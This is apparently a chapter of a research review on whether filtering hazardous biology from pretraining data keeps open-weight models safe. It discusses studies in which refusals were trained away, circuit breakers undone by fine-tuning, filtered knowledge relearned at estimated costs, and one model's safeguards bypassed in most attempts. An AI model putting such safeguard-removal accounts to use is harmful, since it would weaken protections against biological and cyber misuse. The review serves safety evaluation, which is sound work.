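The table gives percent accuracy before any attempt to restore the missing knowledge. The last column is an average over exam questions in 57 subjects and three tests of everyday reasoning and reading.

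| Model | Stricter multiple choice | No visible options | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the stricter multiple-choice questions, they stayed 9 or 10 points above chance. This may mean that some hints remained after the cleaning, or that knowing ordinary biology is enough to rule out some wrong answers.

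Filtering hardly changed the model's general ability. The strong filter lowered the score on exam questions by 1.7 points and left scores on the other three tests almost the same. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model. Still, removing more than 8 percent of the main corpus, including much harmless text, did surprisingly little harm. *Deep Ignorance*, an EleutherAI blog post with the same title as the paper, concludes that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

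A filtered model might also score low because the filter removed many exam-like documents. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 more multiple-choice examples, none about the filtered subject. Both gained about 2 points on the stricter test, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. The filtered model apparently scored lower because it lacked the facts, not because it had less practice with exam questions.

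### Trying to put the knowledge back

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the removed subject. The main runs lasted 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the question writers had drawn on the same papers, so a model that learned the material should have been able to answer the questions.

All the models improved, but the filtered models still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one at the end of the runs, on both versions of the test. EleutherAI counts this as tamper resistance, which it defines as scoring below the unfiltered model after fine-tuning. It doesn't expect filtering to achieve tamper robustness, which would mean withstanding any amount of good training text.

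The difference between the models is easy to overstate, because the unfiltered model didn't know much either. Before fine-tuning, it scored only 11 points above chance when the test didn't show the answer options. A filtered model can therefore regain a good part of what the filter removed and still score below this baseline.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the better safeguards that can be added after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject disrupts its hidden states, while those for other text stay largely the same. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores more, but filtering did slightly better when the answer options weren't shown.

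The model with circuit breaking returned to the level of the unfiltered model after a small amount of fine-tuning on the papers. It also lost its protection when the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to the subject. Fine-tuning on these articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident. Fine-tuning probably undoes circuit breaking because the facts are still in the weights and the model is only blocked from using them. Brief retraining similarly brought back seemingly forgotten facts in the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues. A filtered model has no such facts to recover, so the training would have to supply them.

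One other attack, which altered the models' hidden states directly, gave a less clear result. It raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the version without visible options. The researchers suspect that it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge, which is a good reason to trust the version without visible options more.

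Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing information explains the slower recovery. Their paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, relies on a much shorter test of the same released models.

Public statements about the study went further than the paper. The University of Oxford's August 2025 news release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, describes filtering as "over ten times more effective" than earlier methods. The figure compares how much fine-tuning the safeguards withstood, not how dangerous the models are. Earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps at most, and often within a few dozen. In the same release, Casper says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." This is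 too strong even for the harmless questions in the test, since the scores rose.

### How much training 305 million tokens is

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for longer than in any comparable study they could find with published details. Even so, the 305 million tokens of fine-tuning were about 0.06 percent of the 550 billion tokens the models had already trained on.

305 million tokens is also little text for teaching a model a whole field. Even HEAL, which had the smallest corpus among the domain models listed earlier, trained on about 50 times as many. The difference in unique text is larger still, because the 305 million tokens include repeated text and HEAL's figure does not. The model trained on the raw text of papers, as in continued pretraining, but the amount was closer to that of the short runs that did poorly against retrieval, and the result is what those runs would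 suggest. The study therefore provides evidence about fine-tuning but little evidence about what continued pretraining on billions of tokens would do.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens are "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning in absolute terms. They add that anyone who can run a hundred steps already has the equipment and skills to run thousands more at very little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that the computing for one of their runs would cost about $50.

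That estimate assumes that a suitable dataset already exists, and O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining one to be the main obstacle. They report that the test they used and its accompanying document collections cost more than $200,000 to create. This figure is at most a rough guide, because it also covered writing the questions and work on other fields. Assembling truly hazardous material might take rarer expertise than assembling harmless proxies, but someone with a narrow goal might need less material. The researchers say that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the harm that training on it could do.

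Deep Ignorance also examines how much the choice of text matters. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned on the filtered-out documents that the classifier had rated most likely to be relevant. For the same number of tokens, these raised scores less than the expert-chosen papers did, especially on the version without visible answer options. This supports their claim that the main test was a hard one. But they think the difference would probably shrink if someone had all the removed documents instead of a selection. Filtering also doesn't remove anything from the internet, so its protection depends on how much work it takes to find the right text again.

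### When the text is in the prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in its prompt. To measure the difference, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers about the removed subject. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but easy with the abstract in view. Each model took the test twice, once closed-book and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

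The filtered models scored close to random guessing on the closed-book test. With the abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. EleutherAI suggests that they fell slightly short because a model answers best when it can combine a text with prior knowledge.

We would expect this pattern from the comparisons with retrieval. It is a serious limit on filtering, because many people now use models that can search the web. However, the test made the task easier by giving each model only the right abstract.

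O'Brien and colleagues also argue that if a search tool can find the hazardous text, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. That seems right for a question whose answer appears in one sentence of an abstract. The argument is less convincing when the hard part is understanding a text or combining several, because a capable model could help someone who has already found the documents.

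Circuit breaking did better here. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. The combination was also more robust than filtering alone when the prompt included worked examples. Each method covers some of the other's weaknesses, and the researchers recommend using them together. But no defense in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

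A model's ability to read material that was filtered from its training data can be useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. The developer could train a model without the hazardous facts and give it access to a database of them only when it serves vetted users, such as vaccine researchers. The model could then help those users, and nobody else could extract the facts from its weights.

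### Trying to teach false facts instead

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching a model false versions of facts would make it even more resistant to learning the true ones than leaving those facts out. They tried this partly because researchers at Anthropic had earlier had some success implanting false beliefs. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the scientific papers in two ways. One set contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other was thoroughly scrambled, with school biology in place of the original content. They then mixed these documents into the final stage of pretraining for filtered models.

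The false biology documents seemed to slow relearning slightly on the multiple-choice questions. They didn't help on the other measures, and they often raised the models' scores on the proxy questions, which made the models appear to know more biology.

The researchers offer two explanations. The false documents may have made the models more familiar with the field's vocabulary, which helped them guess answers on the test. And because Claude rewrote each paper separately, the errors were inconsistent, so the models had no coherent false account to learn. If the first explanation is right, a small rise in score after fine-tuning on real papers may also be partly due to familiarity with vocabulary rather than new knowledge, even on the stricter versions of the test.

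### Knowledge and behavior

Other researchers had found that filtering toxic or other harmful text from pretraining data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues tested for this effect using one earlier project's pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models, only one of which was trained on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was considerably easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt.

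Deep Ignorance suggests that filtering works for knowledge but not for behavior. A technical fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily reconstruct it. Rudeness or willingness to comply requires no special information, and a model can learn it from a few examples. This explanation fits the evidence, but the two sets of experiments used models of different sizes from different developers, and the comparison covers only one kind of knowledge. Developers should probably not assume that filtering will work for a hazardous skill that depends more on general ability than on particular facts, as some kinds of programming do.

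### One small model and one subject

O'Brien and colleagues regard the narrow experimental setting as the main limitation of their work. They tested one model size and one subject, using text-only models that were not fine-tuned for conversation. To save money, they stopped pretraining once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the original test, so their models are weaker than others of about the same size. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.3 percent on the questions without visible options, compared with 36.3 percent for their unfiltered model.

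A stronger model that knows more general biology could infer some of the filtered-out facts from related ones, or learn them from fewer examples. The study can't rule this out because it doesn't show how resistance to fine-tuning changes with model size, which the researchers list among the questions for later work.

Deep Ignorance also acknowledges that failed attacks prove less than successful ones. The researchers tried to make their fine-tuning as effective as possible, but someone else might find a better way, so their results are only a lower limit on what a determined person could recover. The study gives good evidence that a filtered model is harder to restore than one with a safeguard added later. It doesn't establish how much training would close the gap completely, which later studies have tried to measure.

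## What it costs to relearn filtered knowledge

Most studies since Deep Ignorance fine-tuned the filtered model until it matched an unfiltered one. This took from about 100,000 tokens to more than a billion, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each group removed and what it counted as a match.

### The compute penalty

When a filter removes a subject from the training data, the model's loss on text about that subject goes up. The size of the increase is hard to interpret because cutting a loss from 3 to 2 takes far more training than cutting it from 10 to 9. Two groups therefore convert the loss into compute, the amount of calculation used in training, by estimating how much an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

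Suppose a filtered model trained with 100 units of compute has a loss of 2.4 on biology text, and an unfiltered model reaches 2.4 with only 5 units. Then

compute penalty = 1 − (5 ÷ 100) = 95%

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that on biology, the filtered model is no better than an unfiltered one that received a twentieth of the training, a penalty of 95 percent. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) makes the same comparison but states it as a ratio, which here would be a 20-fold slowdown. The ratio is clearer when a filter works well, because penalties of 95 and 99 percent look similar but correspond to slowdowns of 20 and 100 times.

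The penalty, which both groups measure before any relearning, is a poor estimate of how much training relearning takes. The unfiltered model in the comparison starts from scratch and has to learn English along with biology, while a filtered model already knows English, so fine-tuning can focus on the missing subject.

### Filtering single tokens

The filter in Deep Ignorance kept or removed whole documents, but most subjects aren't confined to their own documents. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. By their count, only about 23 percent of the documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents that a classifier flagged as medical, only about half of the tokens were medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves some medical text in.

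Their alternative is a small classifier that labels each token as medical or not based on its context, so "virus" can count as medical in an article about flu but not in one about computer security. They used these labels in two ways. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but its predictions of them don't count toward the training loss. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token in the input.

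The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the slowdown on medical text was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token removal. The second number is probably rough, because the smallest model used about 1/900 of the compute of the largest, so the estimate seems to rely on extrapolating the curve for unfiltered models beyond those trained. But the model had clearly learned very little medicine. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it answered that a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat". The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, while their scores on subjects other than medicine and biology stayed about the same.

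Timing matters too. In smaller models, starting the filter 40 percent of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective.

To measure relearning, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical research papers from PubMed until its loss on such papers matched that of the unfiltered model. They compared the filtered models with one that had gone through RMU, a method for removing knowledge after pretraining. RMU trains the model so that unwanted text produces hidden states close to a random vector. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU. Loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many.

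Token removal was therefore about 9 times as hard to undo as document filtering, though its slowdown was more than 200 times as large. It is better on both measures, but the 7,000-fold slowdown greatly overstates the strength of the protection.

Token removal also combined well with refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The token-removal model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

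### Keeping a subject in one part of the model

Any filter lets some text on the unwanted subject through. Shilov and colleagues try to limit the damage by controlling where the model stores what it learns, an approach called knowledge localization. They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject, and text labeled as that subject can change only the reserved weights. They train the model on some of the other text with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

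This helps with mislabeled text because the model comes to use the reserved weights for that subject anyway. In a test with a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, the researchers treated Spanish as the unwanted subject and left a fifth of it, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. This leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

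The main experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The unwanted subject was biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. A weak filter removed only the articles labeled as biology, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the compute penalty for each method. A negative number means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

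| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Knowledge localization | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps, with other articles replacing the missing ones. The strict filter removed one more point of biology knowledge than the weaker filter but did much more damage to related fields. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it left the model about where a third of the normal training would have. Localization removed more biology than either filter and damaged related fields less than the strict one, but it made training on everything else slightly less efficient.

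Shilov and colleagues measured relearning separately, again by fine-tuning until the loss on the removed subject matched the unfiltered model's. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, 85 million with the weak filter, and 92 million with either the strict filter or localization. Localization's 99 percent penalty implies a slowdown of 100 times, about four times the strict filter's, yet relearning took the same number of tokens with both. This may be partly because the 99 percent figure is an extrapolation, since the smallest unfiltered model in the study used more than a hundredth of the compute of the largest.

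The whole corpus contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so undoing the filter took roughly two thirds as much biology text as the filter had removed. The fine-tuning data also included an equal amount of other text. This is fairly demanding, though 92 million tokens is still a small training run by modern standards.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject but doesn't make the subject hard to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add a procedure intended to do that. They first filter out the most medical documents, which account for 20 percent of FineWeb-Edu's tokens. Then, once every 50 steps of pretraining, they train the model for one step to assign lower probability to some of the removed documents. The ordinary pretraining steps in between repair most of the harm to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

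Relearning was again measured by the number of PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text. The table gives this number in millions. RMU here means RMU applied to the filtered model.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4 times |
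| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20 times |

At the largest size, DETER raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 4.09 over the unfiltered model, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone. It raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44, and on other general questions by 0.16, compared with 0.03. The suppression therefore affected mostly medicine but spread somewhat to other subjects. The researchers used a weaker setting for the largest model to keep its general performance comparable, so results across sizes aren't strictly comparable. They also pretrained each model only once.

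Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the improvement, though large in relative terms, is tiny in absolute terms. Every model caught up with the unfiltered one. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.010 percent of the largest model's pretraining tokens, and a single H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI training, would process them in less than a minute. A method that multiplies such a small amount of training by 20 may still leave it negligible.

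But the filtering column also gives reason to doubt the measure. A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from. Shilov and colleagues needed about 700 times that much text to undo a filter on a model of about 250 million parameters. O'Brien and colleagues' larger models still trailed on questions about the missing facts after training on about 3,000 times the hundred thousand tokens.

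A likely reason is that loss on PubMed text depends on style as well as knowledge. The unfiltered model had learned mostly from web pages. A filtered model that is fine-tuned on PubMed quickly learns how research papers are written, which lowers its loss on every sentence. Its loss may therefore match the unfiltered model's before it has learned as much medicine. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia throughout, so their models had little to gain from learning a new style. None of these papers tests this explanation directly, but it fits the biography experiments, in which models that predicted a text almost perfectly couldn't answer questions about it.

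The methods may also rank differently depending on the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi extended fine-tuning to 0.08 percent of the pretraining tokens, DETER still had higher loss on medical questions than filtering alone, but by the end it had no advantage over token filtering.

### Models of proteins and genomes

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of words. They predict the missing parts of a protein or the next letters of a genome, and biologists use them to study how proteins work. Developers often release the weights, and some have left viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution.

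*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* measured how well filtering protects a model. The researchers trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data, and then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had missed. Filtering barely changed performance on other proteins. It lowered performance on viral proteins more in larger models, because only the unfiltered models improved much on those proteins with size.

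The table shows how much compute it took to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting viral sequences. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The table gives ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

| Parameters | Compute for full recovery |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs |
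| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |

The smallest models had recovered by the first test. The largest needed 12 to 20 hours on one H100, which the researchers price at $47 to $79. That price excludes the work of finding and preparing the data. They conclude that filtering works moderately well at lowering performance on viral proteins, but that anyone with a modest budget and the right data can undo it. The right data is easier to get for proteins than for text, since most protein sequences are in public databases.

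Relearning the viral proteins made the 650-million-parameter model slightly worse on other proteins, though the loss was less than a tenth of the gain. Fine-tuning language models on new facts similarly damages their knowledge of old ones.

Evo 2 is a genome model whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some of the excluded material and tested it on related viruses that they had also left out of the fine-tuning data. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

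Less than one hour of fine-tuning on an H100 lowered perplexity on close relatives of the training material to the level of harmless sequences from Evo 2's pretraining data. Learning carried over much less well to more distant relatives. Much longer fine-tuning lowered perplexity by about 20 percent in one case and made no significant difference in another. Excluding one species therefore offers little protection if its close relatives remain in the data, and broader exclusions offer more. Similarly, in the protein study, leaving out some viral families had little effect on how well the models handled the rest.

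Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model could rank mutations by their measured effects. Fine-tuning for about 29 hours on an H100 raised its average rank correlation with laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The new score is close to that of ESM 2, a protein model trained without such a filter. The researchers also report that the filtered model's hidden states contained some information about mutation effects before any fine-tuning.

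They conclude that current filtering may not be very effective. This seems right for close relatives, but the study can't show how much of the filter's effect they reversed, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. ESM 2 is a poor substitute because it has a different design and was trained on different data, and a correlation of 0.164 is weak in any case. The protein study avoids this problem because it includes an unfiltered counterpart for every filtered model.

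### Does size make relearning cheaper?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining. The protein researchers found that larger models needed more, and noted the disagreement. The direction of the trend matters because nobody has run these experiments on models anywhere near the size of today's leading ones, so forecasts for those have to extrapolate from smaller models.

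Much of the conflict probably comes from measuring fine-tuning as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford pretrained their models on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so their largest model trained on about 30 times as many tokens as their smallest. Even if both had needed the same amount of fine-tuning, the share would have fallen by a factor of 30. The protein models all trained on about 315 billion tokens regardless of size, so their share changes in proportion to the amount of fine-tuning.

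DETER's protection can appear to strengthen or weaken with model size, depending on whether relearning is measured in tokens or as a share of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, so pretraining data grew in proportion to model size. Between their smallest and largest models, the fine-tuning needed to undo DETER rose from 0.39 to 2.09 million tokens but fell from about 0.017 to 0.010 percent of pretraining.

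The choice of units can't fully explain the difference between the results. For filtering alone, the number of tokens needed to relearn the knowledge fell slightly as models grew in DETER, but rose in the protein study. The protein researchers had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. Larger models did improve faster with each step of fine-tuning, but they needed more tokens overall because they had a bigger gap to close. The smallest models had gained little from viral proteins before filtering, so they had little to relearn. However, filtering also opened a bigger gap in Rathi and Radford's larger models, so the balance between the size of the gap and the speed of improvement may differ between proteins and medical text.

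It is also uncertain whether the protein trend continues. Each token takes about 4.1 times as much compute at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. If both models needed the same number of tokens, the larger one would need 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is within the measured range of 14 to 24. On this test, the evidence that larger models need more tokens comes from models with up to 650 million parameters. Results on predicting the effects of mutations suggest that the number kept rising beyond that size, but only slightly.

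Someone trying to restore the knowledge has to pay for compute and data, regardless of what share of pretraining that represents. Compute costs will usually rise with model size even if the number of tokens stays the same, because each token takes more calculation. The protein researchers think the cost could plausibly become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but the trend would have to continue far beyond $79. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might instead become less effective again above some model size, because very capable models could learn from the few documents a filter misses.

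### Medicine as a stand-in

The experiments on token filtering and DETER both used medicine as the test subject, partly because models with about a billion parameters do too poorly on tests of dangerous knowledge for a filter to make a visible difference. Models of that size can learn a measurable amount of medicine, which has plenty of public text and established exams. Testing them on biology, a closely related subject, also shows whether a filter removes more than it should.

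Using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject could mislead in either direction. Medicine is everywhere on the web, so a filter has to remove a lot of text and will still miss a good deal. Text on a narrow hazardous subject makes up much less of the corpus, and a filter might catch a larger share of it. PubMed also has plenty of well-edited papers, so these experiments leave out the difficulty of obtaining the text, which O'Brien and colleagues consider the main obstacle to relearning.

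A narrow subject, however, may take less text to relearn than a whole field of science. Medical text also consists largely of recorded facts, so a falling loss on it would be little evidence that a model could do a hazardous task that depends on reasoning or practical skill. Shilov and colleagues make a similar point about their biology results. Their models were too small to test for dangerous capabilities, so the study shows only how well each model predicts text.

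## Testing the worst case before release: gpt-oss

In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with 117 billion parameters, OpenAI tested how capable fine-tuning could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The relearning experiments had used small models, and none was run by a developer deciding whether to release one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in those two areas, then compared it with models that were already available. The comparison contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. It is much less clear whether a test like this can show the most that other people's versions of the model will be able to do.

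### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which isn't very informative if anyone can train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues instead imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of roughly seven figures in dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training on gpt-oss but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

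The researchers first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests.

They then tried to raise its abilities. For biology, they continued the reinforcement learning on tasks based on expert and synthetic data, and let the model search the web as it reasoned. For cybersecurity, they used 264 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the solver has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. They did not release either resulting model.

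### Why they trained the model to search

Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, although supervised training on biology texts would have been the obvious way to add biological facts. They did so because gpt-oss had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, and more could raise particular abilities while largely preserving the model's reasoning. They added web browsing because OpenAI's earlier work had found that it substantially raised scores on biology tests.

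Browsing also makes up for this model's poor factual recall. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, without the web, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered only 16.8 percent of a set of short factual questions and gave wrong answers to 78.2 percent. A model that reasons well but recalls few facts has a lot to gain from looking them up. Browsing is a form of retrieval in which the model writes its own search queries.

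Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool. Much of the knowledge behind the higher scores was therefore either in the weights before this training or on web pages the model retrieved while answering. The training may also have added some facts to the weights, but Tan and colleagues' experiment with secret numbers showed that reinforcement learning is poorly suited to that.

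The study therefore tests what a cooperative model can do with the web, and barely examines how much the model could learn from more text. The researchers list this as a limitation, writing that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge about the world, and that further pretraining, for instance on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might achieve more than reinforcement learning did.

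Wallace and colleagues offer indirect evidence that extra pretraining on biology may not give attackers quick gains. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and also cut the amount of text from several biology-related datasets by about half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After similar training to remove refusals, the two models performed about equally well on biology.

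This inference is weak. Halving a large collection of text still leaves most facts stated many times, whereas the filter in Deep Ignorance removed nearly everything on its subject. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of text, as it did with EntiGraph, halving the text lowers accuracy by only about 30 percent as many points as cutting it to a tenth. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affected their scores.

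### Below o3 and close to other open models

The main comparison was with o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had already released. The researchers used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to approximate what someone could get from it by evading its safeguards. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and the open models |
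|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% | One point above o3 | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below o3 | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | 20% | Below o3 | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below o3 | Clearly above all three |

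The expert scores aren't all calculated the same way. For example, the first is the score of the experts' most common answers, and the last is the score that a fifth of the experts beat. The fine-tuned model easily passed the expert score on the long-form questions but fell short of it on both tests of finding errors in protocols.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

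The comparison with other open models was uneven. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and in their own biology tests they gave the three other models no browsing tool. The other models' worst-case capabilities were therefore probably higher than their scores suggest. This strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, but it also means that nobody had measured how capable the existing open models could become.

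Fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at cybersecurity. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No version of gpt-oss could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of sampling more answers added at most four percentage points. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help, and browsing gave it useful information only 4 percent of the time. Most failures came from general problems, such as giving up on a good approach too early or wasting time on slow commands.

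### The decision to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities, classes a model as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss didn't reach this level in biology or cybersecurity. The researchers also judged that the release would add at most slightly to the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI published the weights on August 5, 2025.

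The first conclusion is hard for outsiders to check. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. In METR's view, OpenAI carried out five of the six. In the remaining one, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose the thresholds or the reasons for them.

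Comparing gpt-oss with o3 is useful, but scoring below o3 doesn't imply a wide margin of safety, because o3 was itself close to OpenAI's High threshold in biology. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except finding errors in published protocols. OpenAI had also begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology only weeks before releasing gpt-oss.

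In its review, METR considered only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and had one reference to an earlier draft removed, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

Open models have improved a great deal since then. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due for release. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to carry out. The network had no active defenders and wasn't one of the five on which gpt-oss failed, so the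 results aren't directly comparable. The leading American models did much better than Kimi K3. Still, an open model could now sometimes complete a long attack, which no version of gpt-oss had managed even on OpenAI's small networks.

RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the researcher Steph Guerra, reports that several recent open-weight models were about as capable in biology as frontier ones, and that her team could remove their safeguards easily and cheaply. Closed models have also improved. By November 2026 OpenAI's flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra, which SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes as highly capable on biology benchmarks. A developer would therefore learn little now from a comparison with o3.

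The documents published with three leading open-weight models of 2026 don't report a test like OpenAI's:

- DeepSeek released V4 in April. The contents of its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), list no section on safety testing, and the separate model documentation from DeepSeek (2026) covers the design, license and training data but not misuse.
- The government institutes tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities without fine-tuning it for attacks, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. NVIDIA's page for the model lists its testing properties as undisclosed.
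- Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives scores on hacking benchmarks but no results from adversarial fine-tuning.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai may have run such tests privately. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights on August 28.

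The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, so their judgment that the safeguards are lax deserves some caution, but most other studies have also found it easy to remove safeguards from open-weight models. Testing the model without its safeguards would therefore be more informative than testing the safeguards.

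### From one test to every derivative

Suppose that a developer has run a thorough test and found nothing alarming. It would like to conclude that no derivative of the model will be dangerous either. The difficulty is that the test tries only some of the possible ways to modify the model, so

best score the tester reached ≤ best score any derivative could reach

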